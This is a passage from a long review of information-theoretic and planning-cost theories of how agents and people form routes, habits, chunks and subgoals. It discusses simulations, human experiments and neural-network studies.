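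A rigid chain of command also did badly if its top unit could process very little information. With only 0.4 bits for the receptionist and 2.6 for each manager, a system where every manager had two fixed operators couldn't correct the receptionist's mistakes. If any manager could pass a call to any operator, the managers ignored the receptionist and sorted the calls themselves. Under the original limits, two arrangements with a bottleneck did considerably worse than the others. In one, only the first unit heard the customer, and in the other, several units heard the customer but a single unit had to choose the answer from their reports.

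The group then compared all the arrangements on 12 tasks, each with 20 states and 20 actions, under 148 sets of limits. The best overall was the one in which two units jointly select one of eight operators, with the two versions of the receptionist system close behind. Two features explained most of the ranking. In the best systems, the units that chose the final action could observe the state directly, and they were highly specialised. The researchers measured specialisation by how far a unit's default is from treating all actions alike:

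S = 1 − H(A)/log₂|A|

Here H(A) is the entropy of that unit's default distribution. S is 0 for a unit whose default makes every action equally likely, and 1 for a unit that always takes the same action.

Hierarchy was not always the best arrangement. When one unit had much more capacity than the rest, it did well by handing work directly to nine operators or by making every decision itself.

The comparison also gives hierarchies an advantage that has little to do with how they are organised. A flat system could use only one of the ten units, while a three-stage system could use three on every decision and keep the others as specialists, with no penalty for the extra units. Most of the limits also gave nearly all units the same capacity, which the researchers acknowledge favours systems that spread the choices evenly. The winning system averaged 2.6 options per unit, compared with 2.9 for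 the two runners-up.

In these simulations, the researchers already know the task and compute the best division of labour for it. *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems* (2019) and *Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems* (2020) use the same two penalties, one on selecting an expert and one on what the expert does, to train specialists from experience.

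## How do information costs over a whole task shape routes, memory and habits?

An agent that considers the information in each choice separately can take an easy first move and end up with a harder journey. Van Dijk gives the example of a driver who has to cross a large city and comes to a complicated roundabout. Driving straight on takes no thought, but leads into the centre, where one difficult junction follows another. Reaching the ring road takes concentration at the roundabout, but the driver can relax afterwards.

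Most of the calculations so far also fixed in advance how often the agent would be in each state. They therefore left out the information processing that an agent can often avoid by choosing a route around the most demanding states.

### Adding up later information

Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, proposed treating information the way reinforcement learning treats reward, by counting what follows from an action as well as the action itself. In the thesis version, the look-ahead information of a state is

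L(w) = D(p(a|w)‖p(a)) + γ Σ p(w′|w) L(w′)

Here w′ is the next state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. The definition is recursive: the information from here on is what the agent needs now plus what it will need from the next state on. The best policy becomes

p(a|w) ∝ p(a) exp(βU(w,a) − γ Σ p(w′|w,a) L(w′))

Compared with the earlier formula, an action now loses probability if it leads to states where the agent will need a lot of information.

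In a small example from the thesis, two routes of equal length lead from a fork to a goal, and the agent has two actions. At the fork, action 1 leads to a route where the agent must alternate between the actions for four steps, while action 2 leads to a route where either action works at every step. An agent that always takes action 2 reaches the goal as fast as possible and needs no information.

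The one-step method usually misses this solution. Starting from a random policy, it settles on tossing a coin at the fork, which uses an average of a third of a bit per step. The agent then takes the demanding route on half of its journeys. It uses both actions equally often there, so its default is to choose each action half the time. Given that default, a coin toss at the fork needs no information, while always choosing action 2 needs 1 bit. Recalculating how often the agent visits each state doesn't help, because it still takes the demanding route half the time.

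Look-ahead information also includes the 4 bits that the agent will need on that route. With γ = 1 and an even default, the formula gives action 2 a probability of 16/17 at the fork. This shifts the default towards action 2, and after further rounds the agent chooses it every time.

The 2011 paper measured the information in a single state by the drop in entropy, H(A) − H(A|w). This drop has the same average as the divergence, but it is negative in any state where the agent is less certain than usual about what to do. Van Dijk switched to the divergence because an uncertain moment shouldn't cancel out information the agent has already processed.

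Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani had earlier defined a similar quantity, information-to-go. As Archer and colleagues explain, it measures the information processed by the agent and its environment together, with one term for the agent's later decisions and another for the environment's response to its actions. Suppose an agent always walks east around a loop of 100 cells. It doesn't use its position to choose its moves, so its look-ahead information is zero. Information-to-go still grows by 6.64 bits per step, because each move determines which of 100 equally likely cells comes next. Minimising it therefore favours short journeys and keeps the agent heading for its goal even under severe limits.

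Information-to-go also includes only information used after the current action, whereas look-ahead information includes what is used to choose that action. The difference matters a great deal at the roundabout, where the driver has to use more information now to need less later.

### Easier routes and cleared paths

In van Dijk and Polani's main simulation, an agent has to cross a grid 40 cells long from west to east, jumping east, north-east or south-east. It can follow a strip of land in the north, either of two paths of lily pads, or a strip of land in the south that ends in water. Each jump carries a penalty of 1, or 10 if the agent lands in the water. Jumps from land always go where the agent aims, but half of the jumps from a lily pad end one cell too far north or south.

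A careful agent can cross the lily pads without getting wet, so these paths give the same utility as those over the northern land. But it has to keep checking which row it is in, whereas on land several jumps are usually safe.

The one-step agent split its northern journeys about equally between the land and the lily pads, while the look-ahead agent took the land whenever it could. In the thesis version, this lowered the average information needed from 1.01 to 0.76 bits per step with no loss of utility. In the 2011 version, the look-ahead agent needed more information during its first five steps, when it was choosing its path.

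The saving of about 25 per cent applies to optimal behaviour, which had an expected utility of −19. It shrank to 10 per cent when utility was allowed to fall to −22.8 and disappeared at −25. Under the tightest limits, the look-ahead agent did slightly worse than the one-step agent. Van Dijk and Polani suggest that the algorithm may have settled on a local optimum, or that look-ahead information only approximates the true total. They add that an agent that needs only modest performance might do better without look-ahead, since estimating future information is also a burden.

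An agent can also change its surroundings to make later choices easier. Van Dijk simulated a robot patrolling a circular track with three lanes, ten steps to a lap and six obstacles. The robot could change lanes to avoid an obstacle, or push it down and drive over it. The robot was penalized for pushing where there was no obstacle, but not for pushing one down. After each lap, each flattened obstacle had a one-in-ten chance of coming back up.

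A robot that ignored how much information it used and chose at random among its best actions used 1.83 bits per step. The one-step method reduced this to 0.45 bits by steering around the obstacles. With look-ahead, the robot kept to one lane and pushed down the two obstacles in it, using 0.13 bits. Comparing the last two figures is fairer, because the first robot was not trying to use less information.

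A robot that learned look-ahead information from experience found the same policy. Early in training it rarely pushed, because pushing was unusual and so needed information. It later settled at about two pushes per 100 steps, just enough to keep its lane clear.

Whether it is worth using extra information at the start depends on the environment. Van Dijk notes that the robot would stop clearing its lane if the obstacles came back soon enough, and that the preference for land would disappear if the river were narrow enough. In both cases, the later saving would be too small to justify the extra information.

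### Memory that the task does not require

In these simulations the agent can see everything relevant to its next move, so it could act optimally without remembering anything. Memory can still reduce how much information it has to take in. Van Dijk used directed information to measure this in the grid where a memoryless agent needs 1.39 bits per move. Directed information counts only the state information that goes into each action beyond what past actions already provide.

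| What the agent remembers | State information per move |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 bits |
| Its last action | 1.14 bits |
| Its last action, with a policy adapted to this memory | 1.07 bits |
| All its past actions | 0.064 bits |

More than 95 per cent of the information the memoryless agent takes in is therefore redundant. The figure is so high partly because every move in this grid succeeds. An agent that looks once at its starting position can work out every later position from its own moves, and reach the goal without looking again. In a noisy world, old actions would reveal less and less about the agent's current position. The adapted policy also needs 1.46 bits for a move made with no memory of the last one, so an agent that often forgets would lose some of the benefit.

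Remembering every action is unrealistic, so van Dijk next let the agent choose what to remember. At each step it selects an action A and a new memory state M′, using its current state W and its old memory M. The information it takes in from the world is then

I(W;A,M′|M)

Minimising this one step at a time leaves the memory unused, because the agent must take in information now to set the memory, which helps only later. Look-ahead information includes that later benefit.

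The test task has two equally long paths to a goal. The agent has to switch between two actions at every step on the upper path and at every second step on the lower path. Without memory, the paths are equally demanding and the agent needs 0.875 bits per step.

With two memory states, the requirement fell to 0.7 bits. Each memory state came to represent the next action, and the agent took the upper path 78 per cent of the time because simple alternation is easier to store. With four memory states, the requirement fell to 0.23 bits. The agent could also follow the lower path by cycling through all four states, which in effect stored the next two actions. It still had to look occasionally because one memory state could be followed by either of two others.

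These models put no penalty on storing, reading or writing memory. A four-state memory can hold up to 2 bits, and the agent consults it at every step to reduce the information it takes in from the world by 0.645 bits. If reading a bit from memory carried a third of the penalty for taking in a bit from the world, using the full 2 bits would cancel the whole benefit. The simulations therefore show that an agent will use memory to avoid looking when memory carries no penalty, but not whether memory would develop, or how large it would become, if it used resources. Van Dijk raises this question and points out that holding a memory unchanged may need a different penalty from constantly rewriting it.

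### Distances that include information

In fog, a mountain walker who heads straight for a hut can miss it on either side. Archer and colleagues describe how mountaineers avoid this by aiming for a point on a fence well to the east, then following the fence west to the hut. The route is longer but takes less attention.

To find such routes in a grid, the researchers measure the distance from a start s to a goal g as

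F(s,g) = expected number of steps + (state information used on the way)/β

The information term is undiscounted look-ahead information. The resulting distance between two places can depend greatly on the direction of travel. In a 5 by 5 grid, a nearly optimal agent needed 5.42 bits to get from a corner to the centre, but 1.42 bits to get back. The outer walls make a corner the easier goal, as in van Dijk's grid without inner walls.

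As the weight on information increased, the corners of larger grids moved closer together on this measure, as if the grid had been wrapped around a ball. This depends on the penalty for hitting a wall, which was only the lost step. A larger penalty would have moved the corners apart.

On an ordinary shortest path, an agent can stop at any cell along the way and go on without adding to the total. Archer and colleagues look for sequences of states that have the same property when the distance includes information:

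F(s,g) = F(s,x) + F(x,g)

They call such a sequence an infodesic, after the geodesic, which generalises the straight line in geometry. The agent can visit the intermediate state x on its way to g at no extra cost. Exact infodesics often contain no intermediate states, so the researchers also accepted approximate infodesics.

In a 7 by 7 grid with tight information limits, the most common intermediate states were the corners, followed by cells on the edges and diagonals. Routes with a low total cost pass through these pivot states. In one example, an agent heading for a cell near the centre first went past it into a corner, then came back along the diagonal. This detour lowered the total cost by 19 per cent, even though the grid had no doorways or other bottlenecks.

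Making a stop can lower the total, even though an agent going straight to the goal could have taken the same route, because the agent may use a different policy, with a different default, on each leg. The most extreme case is a journey from a corner to the cell next to it, with β at 0.01. With a single policy, the agent behaves almost identically everywhere and keeps bumping into the walls. It has about a 1.6 per cent chance of leaving the corner at each step, and the total is 73.9. Going by way of the diagonal neighbour, with one policy for each leg, reduces the total by 85 per cent, to 10.9.

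The calculation leaves out the information the agent needs to keep track of which policy it is using. At this β, one bit counts for as much as at least 69 steps, while the saving is only 63, so the saving would disappear if keeping track took 1 bit over the whole journey. Archer and colleagues acknowledge the omission and expect a complete theory to include a penalty for switching. The problem is smaller when a bit counts for fewer steps, because the two legs then rarely overlap and the agent's position is enough to determine which policy applies.

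Pivot states therefore differ from van Dijk's subgoals, which are defined by changes in goal information and exist only for an agent with several possible goals. A state can be a pivot even for a single goal, because this depends on how easily the agent can reach it and continue from it. A corner, for example, can be a pivot because its walls correct the agent's mistakes. The same corner would also be a subgoal in van Dijk's sense if agents with different goals all went there first, because their moves out of it would begin to reveal their goals.

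Archer and colleagues also propose an experiment, which they had not yet run. People would find their way through a virtual maze while trying to remember their routes, and then estimate the distances between places. If the theory is right, their estimates should match the distances that include information costs.

### Why repeating a sequence saves information

People tend to run through a practised sequence of actions, such as typing a familiar word, as a unit, or chunk. *Policy compression* (Lai, 2024) explains chunking as a way to use less information about the state. Policy compression means lowering I(W;A), which psychologists in this line of work call policy complexity and interpret as the memory needed to store a policy.

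If the agent can also use its previous action, A₋₁, the relevant quantity becomes

I(W;A|A₋₁)

Van Dijk calculated the same quantity for an agent that remembers its last action. The agent's default is now whatever usually follows that action, so it needs state information only to depart from its habit.

Suppose a person has to press a different key for each of four pictures. If the pictures appear in random order and equally often, each key press takes 2 bits of information. Now suppose the pictures always appear in two fixed pairs, A then B or C then D, with the pairs in random order. The person needs 1 bit to tell which pair has started and no more information for the second key, so the average falls to half a bit per key press. But if the experimenter shows D after A, someone who relies on the habit will press the key for B.

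In *Chunking as Policy Compression*, Lucy Lai, Huang and Samuel Gershman tested the theory with an experiment of this kind. They varied how many pictures people had to learn, and compared blocks with and without a recurring sequence. They recorded accuracy and response times, and estimated policy complexity from people's choices. People responded faster within chunks, and their actions depended less on the picture once the previous action was taken into account. They also chunked more when they had more pictures to learn, and chunking left them more memory for the pictures outside the sequence.

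The lower complexity is weak evidence by itself, since the researchers calculated it from the same choices they describe as chunking. Chunks can also be useful for reasons unrelated to memory. *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* shows that a robot learning by imitation can benefit from committing to several actions at once, because this can stop small errors from growing exponentially. The effect of the number of pictures is stronger evidence, because the theory predicts that people will chunk more when memory is scarce. But the experimenters supplied the sequence, so the results are about when people exploit a regularity, not where it comes from.

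*Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off* (Wu, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) tested a related model that balances speed against accuracy instead of utility against bits. In one experiment, three groups practised key presses that came singly, in pairs or in threes. In another, the researchers asked one group to be accurate and the other to be fast. As the model predicted, people chunked more when the sequence contained chunks, and learned longer chunks when they aimed for speed.

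Other experiments have tested policy compression without chunks. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman found across three tasks that people preferred simpler policies and favoured actions they used often. Their policies became even simpler under time pressure. Models of working memory without a limit on policy complexity could not explain these results. In *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set size effects*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) propose that people respond more slowly when their policies contain more state information.

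When people have many actions to choose from, they don't always earn as much as their policy complexity allows. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, most participants came close to that limit, but there were visible shortfalls. Thirteen earned far less than they would have by always choosing a safe action that was available throughout. The number of different actions participants used explained part of the shortfall, which suggests that some simplified the task by considering only a few of the options.

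A possible mechanism in the brain involves the dorsolateral striatum, a region important for habits and timing, which receives input from a much larger number of cells in the cortex. In *Compressed Cortical Input Separates Control from Dynamics in Striatum*, Kumar, Le Cauchois and colleagues (2026) built a neural network with one module for each region and a narrow, noisy channel between them, and trained it by reinforcement learning on three tasks. Training led the cortical module to send simple control signals and the striatal module to produce stable patterns of activity that kept track of time. A module that can keep time by itself needs fewer instructions while a sequence is running.

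## Do people's subgoals follow from information limits or from the cost of planning?

The chunking experiments tested whether people save information by repeating familiar sequences, but not how people choose subgoals or when they settle for a broad category. Someone may walk to the church first and then to the station because this reduces the information they need for each action, or because the route takes less effort to plan in two halves.

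### Precise and broad answers

Braun's group tested the trade-off between utility and information on eleven people, including the lead researcher. In each trial, a half-second video showed a cloud of moving dots, a few of which traced one of twelve ellipses, ranging from nearly a straight line to nearly a circle. People reported the shape by pressing one of 21 buttons. Twelve narrow buttons each stood for one shape, six medium ones for two, and three wide ones for four. A correct answer earned 1 point on a narrow button, 0.8 on a medium one and 0.6 on a wide one. A wrong answer earned nothing.

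Always pressing the correct narrow button takes 3.58 bits per answer, while the medium buttons take 2.58 and the wide ones 1.58. The theory therefore predicts that people will use wider buttons when they can process less information. The researchers made processing harder by adding three levels of noise to the videos and by allowing either 5 seconds or 0.45 seconds for an answer. Each person completed 600 trials in each of the six conditions. In harder conditions, the answers carried less information about the shapes and people chose wider buttons, as predicted. Everyone did the conditions in the same order, with the noisiest videos last, so fatigue may have contributed to the result.

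The researchers then compared each person's score with the highest score possible for the number of bits in that person's answers. If the best score possible without watching the video counts as 0 per cent and this optimum as 100 per cent, people reached about 70 per cent. But when conditions became easier, each extra bit raised their scores by 0.22 points, close to the 0.21 the theory predicts.

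Part of the gap comes from the kind of mistakes people make. All wrong buttons score the same, so an optimal agent has no reason to keep its errors close to the right answer. But people's wrong answers tended to be close to the right one, and people identified the most extreme shapes best. The basic model fitted their answers less well than models that assume people see a noisy version of the shape and then pick the best button.

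That makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a viewer is 60 per cent sure of the exact shape, 80 per cent sure of the pair it belongs to and 95 per cent sure of the group of four. The expected scores are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.57, so the medium button is best even if using information carries no penalty. Braun's group replies that a simple program could identify every shape from the videos, so the uncertainty came from people's limited processing. The experiment is good evidence that people adapt to such a limit, but it doesn't show that they would process less than they could, which is the parsimony hypothesis. The buttons also supplied the levels of abstraction, and the researchers suggest studying how levels develop without them.

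### Steering and doorways

*First-Person Perceptual Guidance Behavior Decomposition using Active Constraint Classification* (Feit and Mettler, 2017) is a study of human steering that cites van Dijk and Polani's definition of subgoals. People drove a simulated vehicle around obstacles from 20 starting positions to a narrow corridor, as fast as they could. The vehicle had a limit on how sharply it could turn, so they had to plan their turns in advance. Feit and Mettler marked a possible subgoal wherever a driver stopped turning and began going straight. These points clustered where several routes came together.

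Feit and Mettler did not calculate goal information, and in this task it would have been zero everywhere because every drive had the same goal. The subgoals they found probably reflect the obstacles and the limits on turning. The clusters are evidence that people divide up a drive in a regular way, but they don't test van Dijk's explanation.

Van Dijk's suggestion about forgetting at doorways has a different problem. On the informational account, someone who has walked through a door can forget which door to take. But people typically complain that they walk into the kitchen and forget what they came for, which they still need to know. That looks more like a failure of memory than an efficient way to clear it. Attempts to replicate the laboratory effect have also had mixed results. Given this mismatch and the mixed results, doorway forgetting is at best weak support for the theory.

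### Storing solutions compactly

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, consider an agent that will face many tasks in one environment. A hierarchy gives the agent a set of options that it can reuse in any of these tasks. To score a hierarchy, they calculate how likely the agent would be to have the right solution to every task if it filled in all its policies at random:

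P(solutions | hierarchy) = Σ P(solutions | policies) P(policies | hierarchy)

The sum is over all the policies the hierarchy allows, and the best hierarchy has the highest score. Each choice among n possibilities that the agent has to specify divides the probability by n, which is the same as adding log₂ n bits to a description of the solutions.

Suppose 20 tasks all require the same five moves to a door, with four possible moves at each step. Specifying the moves separately for every task takes 200 bits. With an option for reaching the door, the agent specifies the five moves once, which takes 10 bits. In each task it then picks the option from five possibilities (the four moves and the option itself), which takes 2.32 bits, for a total of about 56 bits. But the option also adds a possibility everywhere else the agent could start it, so an option that is rarely useful makes the description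 longer.

Solway and colleagues prove that the best hierarchy gives the shortest description of the solutions and also minimises the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of random attempts an agent needs to find a solution. Their theory of efficient planning is therefore also a theory about information. However, it measures the bits needed to write down a whole set of policies, whereas I(G;A|W) measures how much the current goal affects each action. An agent could have a compact set of policies and still need a lot of goal information at a particular junction.

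They tested the theory in four experiments, in which people learned networks of places or solved a puzzle:

| People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Learn which of ten places are neighbours, then choose a site for a bus stop | They chose the two bottleneck places first 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance |
| 10 | Name places on the shortest route through a town of 19 places | They tended to name the bottleneck first |
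| 21 | Say whether a given place lies on the shortest route | They answered correctly sooner when the place was the bottleneck |
| 35 | Solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles that have two equally short solutions | 17 mostly chose the solution that crossed fewer boundaries between regions, and 7 mostly chose the other |

The bus-stop task is the least convincing test of subgoals. People could jump to the stop from anywhere, so the best site was the one closest to all the destinations. The second and third experiments are better tests because they measured which places people thought of first when planning a route. The Tower of Hanoi result extends the idea beyond navigation, although 11 of the 35 people showed no preference.

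Other researchers also use description length to explain subgoals. Archer and colleagues cite a proposal by Maisto and colleagues that people choose intermediate goals to minimise Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* (2016) adds subgoals to a model that plans by probabilistic inference and applies it to the Tower of Hanoi. The model reproduces people's sensitivity to the structure of the puzzle and the trouble some patients have when a subgoal conflicts with the final goal. Such a mechanism could therefore explain this behaviour, but other models of planning might too.

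### Grouping places into clusters

Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020) propose in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* that people assume their surroundings have a hidden hierarchy and try to infer it. A hierarchy makes planning easier because a traveller can first choose a sequence of regions, then work out only the steps to the next region. With an efficient nine-level hierarchy, the time and memory needed to begin a journey through a billion places are on the order of 19 units, compared with a billion for a search without levels.

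In their model, a person weighs each possible hierarchy H against the observed data D:

P(H|D) ∝ P(D|H) P(H)

The assumptions behind these probabilities favour a small number of moderately sized clusters, with many links inside them and few between them. The model also assumes that journeys usually start and end in the same cluster, and that places in the same cluster offer similar rewards. The researchers chose these assumptions partly because they help with planning, but did not derive them by minimising the effort planning takes.

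The model predicts that people who practise different journeys will divide the same map differently. Tomov and colleagues tested this with an underground railway of ten stations in a ring. The 87 participants practised journeys from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, along with random ones. They then had to travel from station 6 to station 1, which takes five steps in either direction. If people had grouped the stations by practised journey, the route through station 5 would cross one boundary between groups and the route through station 7 would cross two. Of the 87 participants, 58 set off towards station 5.

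Repeating familiar moves would not explain this preference, because each route goes against a practised move at three stations (5, 4 and 2 on one side, and 8, 9 and 10 on the other). In another experiment, 127 people first had practice that favoured the route through station 7 and then switched to the original journeys. Their preference shifted accordingly, although the effects were much smaller than the model predicted.

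The learned groups could also lead people to take a longer route. After the researchers removed one station, the route through station 7 became a step shorter, but 53 of 78 people with the misleading practice still set off the other way. Some of them may not have known the map well, because people who had practised only random journeys did no better than chance. So the researchers repeated the experiment with the whole map in view. Most people now took the shorter route, but the misleading practice still affected their choices. Of the 119 people who had it, 52 chose the longer route, compared with about a quarter of those who had practised random journeys.

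In a further experiment, gold mines replaced the stations. The mines were in three groups, and all the mines within a group gave the same number of points. On the test journey, 102 of 174 people (59 per cent) chose the route that crossed fewer boundaries between groups. The points did not affect the length of the route, so the cost of planning does not explain this result. The result suggests that people use their general sense of which places belong together when they plan, though the preference was modest.

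It is harder to tell which theory explains the effect of practised journeys, because goal information also depends on the set of journeys. Tomov and colleagues compared their model with other accounts of how people group places, but not with one based on goal information.

### Counting the cost of search

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) include the effort of planning directly in their account of how people choose subgoals. Suppose someone leaving work needs to get to the post office and already knows the way to a café. If the route from the café is easy to find, going there first and then planning the rest can save effort, even if the walk is slightly longer.

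For a planner at s that is considering a subgoal z, the value of planning a path to z is

R(s,z) = −E[number of steps + search time]

The planner then chooses the best sequence of subgoals on the way to the goal g:

V(s) = max over z of [R(s,z) + V(z)]

Here z can be any available subgoal or g itself, and V(g) is zero. To compare sets of subgoals, Correa and colleagues average V over all the journeys a person might have to make.

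Whether a subgoal shortens a search depends on the search method. Breadth-first search examines everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on. Iterative deepening follows one route at a time up to a set depth, and starts again with a greater depth if it fails. It needs little memory, but it repeats a lot of work. In one simple grid, a subgoal halfway along the route reduced the search time for both methods, but increased it for a random walk, which often reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

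The formula puts no penalty on choosing among subgoals, so adding one can never lower the value. Taken literally, it implies that every state should be a subgoal. The researchers avoid this by scoring each state as if it were the only subgoal available. Their theory therefore predicts where a subgoal is most useful, but not how many a person should have.

They compared the predictions of several theories on all 11,117 connected networks of eight places. With iterative deepening, the subgoals that saved the most search tended to be places with high betweenness, the measure of path traffic that Şimşek and Barto used. With a random walk, the best subgoals tended to be the places with the most neighbours. They knew of no proof linking iterative deepening to betweenness.

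The published version of *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* reports an experiment on 30 of these networks. The analysis included 806 people, after the researchers excluded those who navigated poorly. Each person learned one network by making 30 longer journeys, with short ones in between to even out how often they visited each place. The places appeared in random positions around a circle, so people could not infer the route from distances on the screen.

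People then named a place they would visit on the way from one location to another. For the same journeys, they also said which location they would set as a subgoal. Finally, they picked one place for instant teleportation. The table uses likelihood-ratio statistics to show how much each theory improved on random guessing for two of these questions. Higher values mean a better fit.

| Basis of the prediction | Choice of subgoal | Choice of teleport location |
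|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 307 |
| Search cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 156 |
| Search cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 55 |
| Compact description of solutions | 3,930 | 114 |
| Inferred clusters | 3,679 | 102 |
| How often the person had visited each place | 3,223 | 103 |
| Search cost, random walk | 687 | 40 |

Correa and colleagues interpret the success of betweenness as a sign that people use it as a shortcut for estimating search cost. This is possible, but it uses the theory that ranked second to explain the success of the one that ranked first. The researchers also leave open how people might estimate betweenness without knowing the whole network.

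The answers were only weakly related to the routes people had taken. When a journey had several equally short routes, people had taken one through their stated subgoal 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent expected by chance. People who named subgoals more often also took shorter routes. However, the instructions had suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they use them spontaneously.

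The comparison also puts the compact-description and cluster theories at a disadvantage. These theories divide a map into regions, which the researchers had to convert into individual subgoals. Either the last place inside a region or the first place beyond it could be the subgoal, and the theories' lower scores may partly reflect how the researchers made this choice.

### A town where the theories disagree

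A town has four houses, each at the end of its own road, and all four roads meet at a single crossing. The crossing is the subgoal whether the criterion is path traffic, goal information or search cost. Every journey between houses passes through it. A traveller who arrives there has three possible destinations and needs 1.58 bits of new goal information to choose among them. With iterative deepening, planning via the crossing reduces the average search from 4 locations to 3.5, counting repeat visits.

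The crossing can be stretched into a street with a fork at each end and a square halfway along. Two houses connect to the western fork, and the other two connect to the eastern fork. All journeys between two different houses are equally likely, and the planner can have only one subgoal.

| Measure, for journeys between houses | Either fork | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Share of journeys that pass through | 83% | 67% |
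| New goal information per visit | 0.95 bits | 0 bits |
| Locations examined with a subgoal there | 8.4 | 7.5 |

Without a subgoal, the planner examines 9.8 locations on average. Choosing subgoals by path traffic or goal information now gives the forks, but choosing by search cost gives the square. Travellers choose a road at the forks and have nothing to decide in the square. The square is still a better place to divide the search because it splits every journey across town in half. A fork also helps with these journeys, but much more in one direction than the other.

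Next, open a shop at each fork, and let people travel between any two of the six buildings. The roads stay the same.

| Measure, with shops at the forks | Either fork | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Share of journeys that pass through | 47% | 60% |
| New goal information per visit | 1.45 bits | 0 bits |
| Locations examined with a subgoal there | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Path traffic and search cost now both select the square, because journeys that begin or end at a fork don't count as passing through it. Goal information still selects the forks. Changing the set of destinations can therefore change which theories agree, even when the map stays the same.

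The search method matters just as much. If the planner uses breadth-first search for journeys between houses, no subgoal helps. To plan a journey across town, it examines 5.5 locations without a subgoal and at least 6 with one. In such a small town, starting a second search takes more effort than it saves. The planning-cost theory therefore predicts subgoals only for particular combinations of map and search method.

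### What the experiments have compared

None of these experiments on people separates goal information from search cost. Solway and colleagues used networks with obvious bottlenecks, where most theories predict the same subgoals. Correa and colleagues used more varied networks, which let them distinguish several theories, but they did not test one based on goal information. Their results favour search cost over the two theories based on regions, but don't show whether people also prefer places where they need new goal information.

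Solway and colleagues found a possible difference between the theories. When they calculated the best hierarchy for a building with four rooms, it sometimes singled out a cell near the centre of a room. They noted that this matched van Dijk and Polani's finding that goal information changes at such places, but they treated the result as a nuisance because it depended on which of several equally short paths they had assumed. They then searched 100,000 sets of paths for the one whose traffic came closest to the average over all shortest paths.

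Averaging over all the equally short paths was reasonable for predicting the average behaviour of many people. But van Dijk's crossings depend on which of those paths the agent prefers, so if people have similar preferences, averaging would hide the effect.

People might also favour places with high betweenness for a reason other than information limits or the effort of planning. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained neural networks to produce shortest paths on the 30 networks of places from the experiment by Correa and colleagues. When a new journey had several shortest paths, the neural networks more often produced the one through places with higher betweenness, even though training had presented the alternatives equally often. This bias was small but consistent, and it did not appear in neural networks trained on random routes.

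Places with high betweenness appear in the solutions to many journeys, so a system that learns from those solutions can acquire a general bias towards those places. Li and McClelland put no explicit penalty on information or search time. People who have practised many efficient routes could develop the same bias, so a preference for such places is not enough to show that they are saving information or planning effort.

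## Do trained neural networks form subgoals under such limits?

Li and McClelland trained their networks without a penalty on information, but other researchers have trained networks with one. These networks learn by trial and error or from recordings, so the researchers don't have to solve the task exactly or write out a table of utilities. They can check whether a network divides behaviour at the subgoals, and sometimes whether it still does so without the penalty.

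### Subgoals in a network that predicts actions

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks on recordings of agents to predict an agent's next action from everything it had seen so far, just as language models learn to predict the next word. In one world, the agent walked around a 7 by 7 grid and had to step on coloured cells in a set order. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant had to do the same on a 4 by 4 grid by controlling its eight joints. The recordings contained no rewards or instructions.

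The researchers had built subgoals into the tasks. The grid world had four, each requiring the agent to visit two colours one after the other. Each of the 16 training tasks was a sequence of three subgoals, and the test task was a sequence of six. None of the test task's five transitions between subgoals occurred in the training tasks.

The researchers tested whether the predictor represented the subgoals by training simple classifiers to read the current subgoal from the network's internal activity. Accuracy rose from 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent around the middle, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. No classifier could be right all the time, because an agent's first steps towards one colour are often also steps towards another. The predictor's training did not penalise information, so learning to predict actions was enough for the network to pick up the subgoals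 in the data.

The researchers then froze the predictor and trained one small adjustment to its middle layer for each subgoal. Switching on an adjustment made the predictor head for the matching subgoal. Switching the adjustments on in the right order solved the longer test task with a high success rate, but the researchers still had to supply the subgoals and the switching times.

### Learning when to switch

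A second network, the metacontroller, had to discover both without labels. At each step it proposes a code õ, and a switch s between 0 and 1 determines how far the proposal replaces the current code:

oₜ = sₜõₜ + (1 − sₜ)oₜ₋₁

The metacontroller turns the code into an adjustment of the frozen predictor. During training it sees the whole recording, including the future, because an agent's subgoal often becomes clear only later. A penalty limits how much of this information gets into the code:

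minimise Σ [−log p(aₜ | past, oₜ) + D(qₜ‖N)/β]

Here qₜ is the distribution the network draws its proposal from, N is a fixed bell-shaped distribution, and β weights accurate prediction against information.

The formula discourages switching, even though no term penalises it. While the switch is closed, the proposal has no effect, so it can match N and carry no penalty. If the switch opens, an uninformative proposal would replace the code with noise, so the metacontroller has to send the subgoal again. The metacontroller uses the least information by sending each subgoal once and holding it, much as van Dijk's layered agent saved information by keeping a coarse choice for several moves. The design also favours sending the whole subgoal at once, whereas van Dijk's agent can take in its goal piece by piece, as the routes to different goals diverge.

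After training, the switch stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to nearly 1 when the recorded agent changed subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call the match essentially perfect, but they judged it by inspecting the switching patterns, not with a numerical score. When they forced a "go to blue" code on the ant partway through a run, its success in reaching blue rose from 23 to 36 per cent. For a transition that never occurred in training, the right code raised success from 10 to 24 per cent. The codes therefore work as subgoals in new situations, though not reliably. The researchers had collected them from randomly sampled behaviour, which may have made them less precise.

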